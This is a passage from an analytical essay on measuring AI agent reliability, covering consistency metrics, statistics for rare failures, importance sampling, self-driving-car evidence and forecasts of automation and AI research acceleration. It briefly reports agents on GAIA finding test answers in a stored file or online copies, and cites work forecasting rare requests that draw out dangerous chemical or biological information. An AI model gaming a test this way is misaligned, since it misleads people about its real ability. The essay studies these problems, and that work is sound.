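The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. The agents did each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data.

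For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With many runs, A would score 0.93 and B 0.81. An earlier version of the metric wrongly gave a zero to every task with mixed results. An agent can score high by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

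Accuracy has risen much more than reliability. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 80.0% of tasks and has an overall reliability of 0.85. The least accurate has a reliability of 0.69.

The most and least accurate agents differ by 63 points in accuracy but by only 0.16 in reliability. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because an agent that nearly always fails can still score high on consistency, so reliability starts from a higher level. The most accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 76% smaller than the least accurate agent's on accuracy and about 52% smaller on reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

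Discrimination matters most for an agent like A, because a firm could use the agent's confidence to decide which subtasks to send to a person. A discrimination score of 0.5 means an agent's confidence is no better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. The tracker's top-ranked agent scores 0.75, but the most accurate one scores only 0.54. Calibration is easier to improve. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 80% confidence, but those reports don't help anyone find the failures.

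Overall reliability is the plain average of the first three groups in the table. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out so that a good average can't hide rare severe failures. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtract the result from 1. Low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. This score can still make serious problems look small. The second-ranked agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks, with an average severity just above medium, and scores 0.97. A firm that would lose a thousand times as much from a severe violation as from a minor one needs different weights.

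In *New Paper*, their summary of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also consider whether reliability will still matter if accuracy gets high enough. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy first. They think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last, so they don't expect agents to reach perfect reliability in three years, even though extending the current trend in a straight line would give that result.

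Higher scores aren't always better. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is consistent but useless. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could improve the metrics without fixing the underlying failures. Their own earlier runs on GAIA had a related problem, because agents could find the answers in a stored file or in online copies of the test, which the researchers have since blocked.

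### The case against tail weighting

People disagree about weights, and a developer can choose ones that favor its own model. Even equal weights are a judgment about value. But a buyer can often choose between two agents without knowing the exact weights. Suppose A is improved so that it never fails a common subtask but still solves only 20% of the hard ones. Its plain average is then 96%, higher than B's, but B is better if the hard subtasks account for more than 6.2% of the value, so the buyer only has to decide whether their share is above that threshold.

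Benchmark makers can also check whether the choice of weights changes the ranking. *Claw-Eval* varied α, the weight on completion, from 0.5 to 1. The rankings by average score had a correlation of at least 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The choice of α therefore matters little for comparing those models, though a stable ranking doesn't show that the weights are right.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* shows that strict scores can hide progress. Ten of the 17 models tested completed no task perfectly. The best, Grok 4.5, earned a perfect reward on 19.6% of tasks and at least 0.95 on 28.3%. Across all runs, 6.4% reached 0.95 and 30.8% earned less than 0.05. The other 62.8% made partial progress that a pass rate doesn't count. Kimi K2.6 reached the 0.95 threshold on no task, but its average reward was 0.25 and its highest was 0.94.

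The average reward shows this progress, but it is a poor guide to whether the work is usable. In 14 runs, an agent stopped on its own with a reward of at least 0.75 but below 0.95. Seven models stopped early on the same legal task, at rewards between 0.80 and 0.87, with about 20 minutes left. A client deciding whether to accept the work needs the strict result, though researchers still need partial credit to track progress.

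Scores for the worst tasks are also noisy, and they are too low if testers use the same runs to choose the tasks and score them. Suppose B tries 100 equally hard tasks five times each. It will fail some of them once or twice by chance, so its five worst tasks will have an average success rate of about 71%, although its true rate on each is 95.05%. Testers can remove this bias by scoring the chosen tasks on a new set of runs. The score will still vary from test to test because it depends on few tasks.

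Price weights are harder to defend. Xu and colleagues warn against treating pay or working hours as a measure of economic return, and both are even worse measures of what a failure costs. A client who rejects a $5,000 design may lose only time, but a $50 database update that erases customer records could cost a company far more than $5,000.

A firm can base its weights on its records of refunds, repairs and lost customers. New kinds of work have no such records, and even long records may not include the worst possible failure. A firm can still work out how large the damage would have to be to change its decision. B is better than the improved A if each failed hard subtask does damage worth more than about a quarter of a completed subtask's value.

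## How many trials does it take to measure a rare failure?

A scoring rule can weight a hard subtask properly only if testers know how often the agent fails at it. An agent that completes 100 test tasks without a failure could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%, which would mean nearly 300 failures in a month of 10,000 tasks.

### The 3/n rule

If an agent fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A run of 300 trials without a failure therefore puts the bound at 1%, which fits METR's estimate that a 99% horizon would need about 300 tasks in each band of lengths. A bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure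 among n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more trials than bounding it, because precision depends on the number of failures seen. A count of x failures has a relative standard error (its typical sampling error as a fraction of the count) of about 1/√x, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a walking robot that fails in 0.036% of its runs. On average, testers would need about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. If the failure rate were 1 in 100,000, they would need 10 million runs to see 100 failures.

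These figures assume that the trials are a random sample of the work and that the grader notices every failure.

### When a random sample misses the hard cases

Suppose a hard kind of subtask makes up 1% of the work. A random sample of 200 tasks has a 13% chance (0.99^200) of containing none. Samples of this size contain two on average, and about 95% contain four or fewer.

If the agent passes both hard cases, its failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 78% by the same 95% standard. Showing that the rate is below 10% takes about 30 hard cases without a failure, and a random sample needs about 3,000 tasks to contain that many.

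### Repeating a task or drawing a new one

Testers can spend extra trials on repeating the tasks they have or on drawing new ones. Repeating a task reduces the uncertainty about how often the agent succeeds at that task. Drawing new tasks also reduces the uncertainty about whether the sample happened to be easy or hard. For T tasks with k attempts each, the variance of the average score is

(between-task variance)/T + (within-task variance)/(T × k)

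Extra attempts shrink only the right-hand term. Agent A from the opening example succeeds on 99% of common subtasks and 20% of hard ones, which are 5% of the total, so its results vary a lot between tasks. Agent B has the same 95.05% success rate on common and hard subtasks, so its results vary only within tasks.

| Test | Standard error for A | Standard error for B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one attempt each | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
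| 200 tasks, five attempts each | 1.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited attempts | 1.2 points | 0 |
| 1,000 tasks, one attempt each | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

For A, a thousand runs are much more useful on new tasks than spent repeating old ones. Repeats are still the right choice for a firm that wants to know whether an agent always fails a particular request or only occasionally does.

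New tasks have limits too. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 22 agent benchmarks to find out what makes their rankings unreliable. One cause is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, because some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. Within a benchmark, they define the reliability of a ranking of models as

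M / (M + I/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

- M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
- I is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and t is the number of tasks.
- S is the same for particular scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds.
- R is the remaining noise.

If S equals M and the benchmark uses one scaffold, reliability can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has. A second scaffold raises that limit to 0.67. In the real data, Hardy and colleagues found that adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10. For rankings across varied work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

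Ranking reliability is less of a concern for a firm that has already chosen its model and scaffold, because rankings of complete systems had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. But even a perfectly reliable ranking doesn't show how often the top system fails at a rare subtask, and adding similar tasks won't help if none of them include that subtask.

### Cheaper tests that drop the tail

Agent tests are expensive, so testers have a reason to run fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. The proposal draws on educational testing theory, in which a task with pass rate p gives information about an agent's ability in proportion to p × (1 − p). This peaks at 50%, and a task with a 98% pass rate gives about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% pass rate.

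The filter works well for ranking. It removed 44% to 70% of the tasks from seven benchmarks, and rankings on the remaining tasks had correlations of about 0.90 to 0.99 with rankings on the full benchmarks. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less stable when the scaffolds changed. Using only the hardest tasks lowered the ranking correlation to 0.64, because agents can't be ranked by a task they all fail.

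However, the filter discards the tasks that a study of rare failures needs. A task that no agent solves might be a bottleneck in the job, and a task that agents fail 2% of the time might be the check on a wire transfer. Two agents could have the same score on the remaining tasks even if one failed 5% of the routine work and the other 0.1%. Ndzomga's evidence for the filter doesn't address this, because he judged each subset by how well it reproduced the ranking by average score. He recommends against using the filter for claims about absolute capability, and advises rerunning the full benchmark after a large jump in agents' capabilities.

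### Oversampling and reweighting

Testers who know which subtasks are likely to be hard or costly can divide the work into groups, or strata, and test each one separately. They then weight the results by each group's share of the real work:

estimated failure rate = W1 × f1 + W2 × f2 + ... + Wm × fm

Here W1 to Wm are the shares of the work, which add up to 1, and f1 to fm are the failure rates measured in each group.

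Suppose hard subtasks are 1% of the work, and agent A still fails 1% of the common subtasks and 80% of the hard ones. A tester runs 100 of each and sees 1 failure on the common subtasks and 80 on the hard ones. The raw failure rate is 81 out of 200, or 40.5%, which greatly exaggerates how often A fails at work. Weighting each rate by its share of the work gives an estimate of 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 80%, or 1.79%.

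Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual tests. If P is the probability of drawing a task from the real work and Q the probability of drawing it in the test, each failure counts P/Q:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × (sum of P/Q over all the failures in N tests)

A common task has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and a hard one has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is (1 × 1.98 + 80 × 0.02)/200, again 1.79%.

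In this example, oversampling hard subtasks lets the tester estimate A's failure rate on them to within about 8 percentage points, whereas 200 tasks drawn at random would include only about two hard ones. The overall failure rate is no more precise, with a standard error of about one percentage point under either method. The better estimate for hard subtasks matters a great deal if hard failures do much more harm than common ones. If one hard failure does as much harm as 100 common failures, A's expected loss per task is equivalent to 0.81 common failures. The stratified test measures that loss with a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.63 for the random sample.

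The shares have to be accurate, though. If hard subtasks were really 2% of the work, the expected loss would be about twice as large. A firm can estimate the shares from its own records, which is far cheaper than running agents on thousands of extra tasks.

### Searching for failures

Often nobody knows beforehand which tasks are hard. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to find them. They turned grade-school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, made about 100,000 versions of each, and asked three small models to solve them. Failures were rare but heavily concentrated. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

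Their procedure starts by drawing versions at random. It then makes the names and numbers that appear in the failures more likely in the next round, and repeats. Finally, it estimates the failure rate with the P/Q weights. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs as this procedure, but it needed less than four times as many in a case where failures were more scattered. The models were all more than 99.9% accurate, yet their failure rates on one template differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

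The method depends on finding all the important clusters of failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the estimate goes wrong when the search neglects one. Suppose a kind of task makes up 1% of the work but only one in 100,000 tests, because the search has concentrated on other clusters. A run of 1,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be too low. If the run includes one such failure, its weight of 1,000 adds 100 percentage points to the estimate. Kim and colleagues limit this problem by drawing some of the tests from the original distribution. If a tenth of the tests come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10.

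Testers can also break a rare failure into stages. A 1-in-100,000 failure might take five steps, each of which happens one time in ten once the previous one has happened. Testers can estimate each probability with a modest number of runs and multiply the results. They need some measure of how close a run came to failing, and *SCARCE* (2026) proposes learning one from data when experts can't define one.

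Adversarial testers look for any input that makes the system fail, by hand or with an optimizing program, rather than estimating a failure rate. Their search can reveal a kind of failure that no random sample would contain, but it doesn't show whether users encounter that failure daily or practically never. Finding no failures doesn't prove the system is safe, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. The two methods work well in sequence. After a search finds a new kind of failure, the testers add it as a stratum and estimate from usage records how often it comes up.

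### Extrapolating from near misses

An agent can come close to failing without doing so, and near misses contain information about failures too rare to observe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use them to predict the worst case among many more queries than they test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behavior. This can require hundreds of attempts at the same query, unless the model's own word probabilities reveal it.
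2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a line for many distributions.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert it back to a probability.

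For example, suppose the line passes through a score of −1.5 (a probability of 1.1%) at 1 query in 100 and −1.0 (6.6%) at 1 in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score, so the line reaches 0 (37%) at 1 in 100,000. A model that almost never misbehaved in a test of 1,000 queries would then probably receive a query in deployment that triggers the behavior more than a third of the time.

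Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of failure on the worst query out of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast based on all the scores, instead of only the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

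Later results were less encouraging. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to toxic prompts from real users and measured how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They suggest training models so that their highest scores fall closer to a line. In their experiments, this made forecasts considerably more accurate. But it requires retraining the model, which an outside tester can't do.

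### What self-driving cars have shown

Developers of self-driving cars met the problem of rare failures early. In 2016, when Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving it would take to prove such cars safe. They used the failure rates of American drivers as the standard. The table's figures are all for 95% confidence.

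| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher than that, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

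The figure of 275 million miles follows from the 3/n rule, with each mile counted as a trial. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and called for simulations, focused tests and pilot studies as well.

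Their calculation ignores what engineers know about a car before it drives. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher replies that test miles should add to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose engineers have good reasons to be 90% sure that a system fails once in 10,000 trials, and otherwise expect it to fail once in 100. After 300 trials without a failure, they can be 99.4% sure of the lower rate. The 3/n rule alone would only put the rate below 1%. The 99.4% figure depends on the reasons for the initial 90%, and those may be weak for a new kind of AI agent.

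Ten years later, there is enough fleet data to answer part of RAND's question. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. An independent study of about 50 million miles, described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

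There is less evidence about the more severe outcomes. In data up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 47, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. A count of three is compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even if the human rate is known exactly. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a fleet with no fatal crashes would barely have reached the lowest threshold in the table.

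The data also get thinner when they are divided by place, so each city needs its own sample, just as each subtask does. Waymo (2025) made no comparison for Atlanta or Mountain View in its September 2025 data because its cars had driven too few miles there. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to Austin as an exception to the pooled result.

Most of this evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers. That was tolerable because the fleet grew gradually and single crashes did limited damage. Collecting the evidence also required dependable records of both failures and miles, and Waymo updates its figures on the same schedule as the crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires. Firms that collect incidents from AI agents also need to count all the tasks attempted, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks is a much higher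 failure rate than ten in a million. They also have to find failures that nobody reports. RAND's figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles rises to about 382 when estimated unreported crashes are included.

### Subtasks missing from the sample

None of these methods can measure a kind of subtask that the test excludes. In the importance-sampling formula, Q is zero for that subtask, so its failures never enter the sum. Waymo's 270 million miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta, where it rarely snows, but the company is preparing driverless service in snowy Denver. Reweighting the existing miles can't reveal the crash rate in a snowstorm, because almost none of them were driven in snow.

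Extrapolation has the same weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that forecasts based on common inputs can't be accurate when a model's behavior on those inputs is a poor guide to its behavior on rare ones. Their example is a prompt type that appears once in 100 million queries. A test of a million queries would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

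Drawing test tasks from records of real work helps because the records can contain subtasks that no test author would have imagined. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no unfamiliar kind of subtask, the 3/n rule implies that unfamiliar kinds make up less than about 0.1% of that work. The rule does not limit how much damage a failure at one of them could do.

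## How should forecasts of autonomy change?

Forecasts of when agents will do whole jobs by themselves usually extend a trend. METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, has doubled every few months. A forecaster can extend that trend to tasks that take a day, a month or a year and expect agents to take over jobs made up of such tasks. The table lists the steps in that argument and how a hard subtask can make each one fail.

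| Step in the argument | How a hard subtask can break it |
|---|---|
| The trend continues | Further gains depend on a skill that isn't improving |
| The benchmark's tasks resemble the job's | The benchmark leaves out the hard subtask |
| The agent succeeds often enough | A 50% success rate on each part leaves almost no finished projects |
| The agent can get the information and permission it needs | Only a colleague knows the answer or can approve the decision |
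| Firms hand over the work | One remaining subtask, or legal liability for it, keeps a person in the job |
| Fewer people then do the job | The people who remain do the hard subtask better, and demand grows |

A rising average is evidence mainly for the first step.

### Why people kept writing their own emails

In *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* (2025), Epoch AI asked why so little work had been automated when the best model could do hour-long tasks half the time. People still wrote emails, for example, even though most take less than an hour.

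Part of the answer is that METR's tasks mostly involve software. A forecaster who had measured time horizons on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, yet those computers automated almost nothing else. Reliability matters too, because the same model's horizon was far shorter at the success rates that many jobs require. Epoch AI argues that the model's failures aren't excused by the fact that people failed about half of the hour-long tasks, since many of those people lacked expertise or gave up, partly because of how METR paid them.

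The remaining reason is that real tasks depend on one another. Answering an email about a job requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. Splitting the work into smaller pieces doesn't remove these dependencies. If it did, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy.

The figures in the essay are now out of date. The 50% horizon rose from 1 hour to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's original tasks are too easy to measure newer models. Progress at high reliability is harder to establish, because the 99% horizon depends heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. Missing information also explains less of agents' failure than it did. Agents in CoworkerBench have a mailbox, company files and colleagues to ask, but GPT-6.2 Astra still fails about a third of the workdays, mostly because it mishandles information that was available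 to it.

### Too early, then too late

Suppose a project requires 20 subtasks, 19 common and one hard, and a benchmark weights them all equally. Suppose also that an agent improves on the common subtasks for years before it learns the hard one.

| Year | Common subtasks | Hard subtask | Average score | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 0% | 90.3% | 0% |
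| 3 | 99% | 0% | 94.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 2% | 94.6% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 90% | 99.0% | 82% |

A forecaster who expects automation once the average passes 90% is three years early. By year 4 the average has almost stopped rising, and a forecaster who concludes that progress has stalled will not predict the jump from 2% to 82% in the following year.

The jump is this large only because the agent learns the hard subtask suddenly. Mertens and colleagues found mostly gradual gains on text-based tasks. Gradual gains would spread the change over several years, but the average would still be a poor guide to when it happens.

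It is better to forecast each bottleneck separately. If a job has three, agents can do the whole job only once they can solve all three. Suppose there is a 50% chance, for each bottleneck, that agents can solve it by the end of 2028. The chance that they can solve all three by then is 12.5% if the bottlenecks are independent, but 50% if the same advance would solve all of them. The forecast for the whole job therefore depends heavily on whether the hard subtasks are hard for the same reason.

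### When 90% of tasks become free

A lasting bottleneck doesn't mean that AI will have small effects. Suppose workers are spread evenly over all tasks in an economy, and machines then supply unlimited amounts of 90% of them. In the CES function with an elasticity σ below 1, tasks in unlimited supply drop out of the sum, because ρ is negative and an infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero. If a share m of the tasks still needs people, and only the workers already doing those tasks continue to do them, output is multiplied by

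(1/m)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If all the other workers move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets 1/m times as much labor, and output is multiplied by

(1/m)^(1/(1 − σ))

With m at 10%, the two formulas give these results:

| Elasticity | Output if workers can't move | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 (perfect complements) | No rise | 10-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |
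| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Even with perfect complements, a workforce that can retrain produces ten times as much. This is the focus effect across an economy, and it has the same weakness, because a displaced accountant may not be able to do the work that remains.

How long a rise in output takes matters as much as its eventual size. A tenfold rise means growth of 26% a year if it takes a decade, but 2.3% a year if it takes a century.

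### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links, the economists' term for bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed version of the economists' case.

Jones and Tonetti begin with simple calculations in which displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3. If cognitive labor accounts for a third of the economy, an unlimited supply would raise output by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, or 19% if the formula is calculated exactly. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, while capital stayed where it was, the gain would be 48% under the same function.

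A later article by Jones, summarized by Conversable Economist (2026), assumes AI replaces half of all inputs and again reports a gain of 19%. That matches an elasticity of 0.2. The elasticity is hard to measure, and a small increase to 0.3 would nearly double the gain, to 35%.

In Jones and Tonetti's main model, a firm uses a machine for a task when the machine is cheaper than a person. Machines improve faster than people do, so firms automate more tasks over time. The extra output pays for research, which improves the machines further.

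To calibrate the model, they estimate that machines in US private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. Machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve those tasks every 41 years. If machines had taken over no new tasks since 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

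If AI continues this pattern, growth speeds up gradually. Income per person in 2060 is higher than it would be under steady growth by 19% in one version of the model (Jones and Tonetti, January 2026), 13% in the next (March) and 15% in a third (Jones, May). In a second scenario, where all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, according to the May slides. In the March version of this scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

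The estimates have serious caveats. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT judge which tasks machines performed in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was really half as fast, the estimated 3.6-point advantage of machines shrinks to 0.1. They chose the 0.5% annual improvement in human task performance by introspection. The computer-industry scenario begins with growth above 4%, about twice the actual rate.

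Their condition for explosive growth shows which assumption matters most. Growth eventually explodes if this ratio is above 1:

(human improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

With the historical figures, this is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%)/3%, or 0.98. Lowering the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.2 reduces it to 0.88, while doubling the automation rate raises it to 1.8. So the forecast depends less on the exact elasticity than on whether AI will automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

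### Models that expect faster growth

The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) disputes the automation rate. Earlier machines each did one kind of task, whereas what AI systems learn now carries over from task to task, so the historical pace may be a poor guide. Bayesian Investor expects robots that match a typical worker by about 2030 and economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. Weak links such as energy supply would remain, but human labor would no longer hold back output.

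This forecast assumes that trends like METR's extend to physical work. METR's own results give reason to doubt this, because time horizons were far shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, and folding sheets or wiring a house requires touch as well as vision.

In GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, the share of tasks that AI can do rises with the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. In the model, investors build more data centers when they expect automation to be profitable, and the resulting output finances still more. Tasks are complements in GATE too, but the computing power behind AI has been growing several-fold a year, so automation can spread far faster than Jones and Tonetti's 1.7%.

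The weak point in forecasts of autonomy is the curve that converts computing power into a share of tasks, because nobody has observed most of it. If a bottleneck depends on permission, trust or data that nobody has recorded, more computing power won't remove it on the schedule the curve predicts.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI research is a small part of the economy, so the calculation that gives 2% for unlimited software would give even less for AI research. But that calculation leaves out the possibility that better AI research speeds up the automation of everything else. The most important question for these forecasts is therefore whether AI research has lasting bottlenecks.

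The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

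The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that AI's part of the acceleration is about 1.7 times. That speed-up is compatible with very different bottlenecks. AI might have eliminated 41% of the time that research takes and left the other 59% untouched, in which case improving AI at the same tasks would add nothing. Or it might have halved the time needed for 82% of the work. Speeding up that 82% further could then make research up to 5.7 times as fast as it was without AI.

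Choosing experiments may be the untouched part. Jones observes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The useless evaluation designs in METR's tests and GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment for Epoch AI partly support this. However, Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" is Anthropic's own category, and people still led most of the work, but the change took only six months.

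Computing could also be a bottleneck. Suppose it accounts for half the cost of research and stays fixed, while AI provides unlimited research labor. By the formula for workers who can't move, research would become 1.35 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.3, 2 times at 0.5 and 5 times at 0.7, with no limit at 1. If METR's estimates are right, the 1.7-fold speed-up exceeds the ceiling for 0.3 and implies an elasticity of at least 0.43. That would be evidence against a very tight computing bottleneck, although the share of one half is an assumption and progress on benchmarks isn't the same as research output.

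Building and running hardware matters more over longer periods. People still have to build data centers, connect power and replace failed parts. This work can lag behind for a while if better algorithms alone can sustain rapid progress, but research will have to wait for construction if each advance needs ten times as much computing.

### How the AI Futures Project bridges the gap

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's forecasting model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model accounted for the difference between benchmarks and real work by requiring a very long time horizon before counting coding as automated.

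In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts for the automated coder to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

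The faster doubling has the larger effect. Going from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings. At one doubling every 4 months, that takes 43 months, 16 fewer than at the slower rate. Requiring three years instead of one would add only about 6 months. Steady doubling at that rate from early 2026 would reach one year in late 2029, so a median of mid-2028 presumably relies on the trend speeding up.

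Forecasters can roughly allow for bottlenecks by requiring a long time horizon on METR's tasks. This accounts for the difficulty of coordinating a large project only if that difficulty grows with task length. If the bottleneck is a skill the tasks don't test, no horizon is long enough to account for it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

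They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles and extend that trend to the level they expect of an automated coder. They use AI revenue as a separate guide. Both measures reflect real work, including its bottlenecks, but a bottleneck can still break the trend. If people have to do a tenth of the engineering at the old speed, uplift can't exceed 10, whatever the earlier trend.

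METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecast abruptly. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect the milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

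The group's record illustrates how benchmarks and real effects can diverge. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), progress on the quantities that *AI 2027* predicted was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace by July 2026. Yet if METR is right about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research, the most important effect in the scenario, was at a level in October that the scenario had predicted for five months later.

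### The disagreement in November 2026

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel, a podcaster, had argued until recently that models learn too poorly on the job to replace many workers, but changed position largely because of mathematics. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Those questions are much of the point of mathematics, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe produces a better model, and it can measure that.

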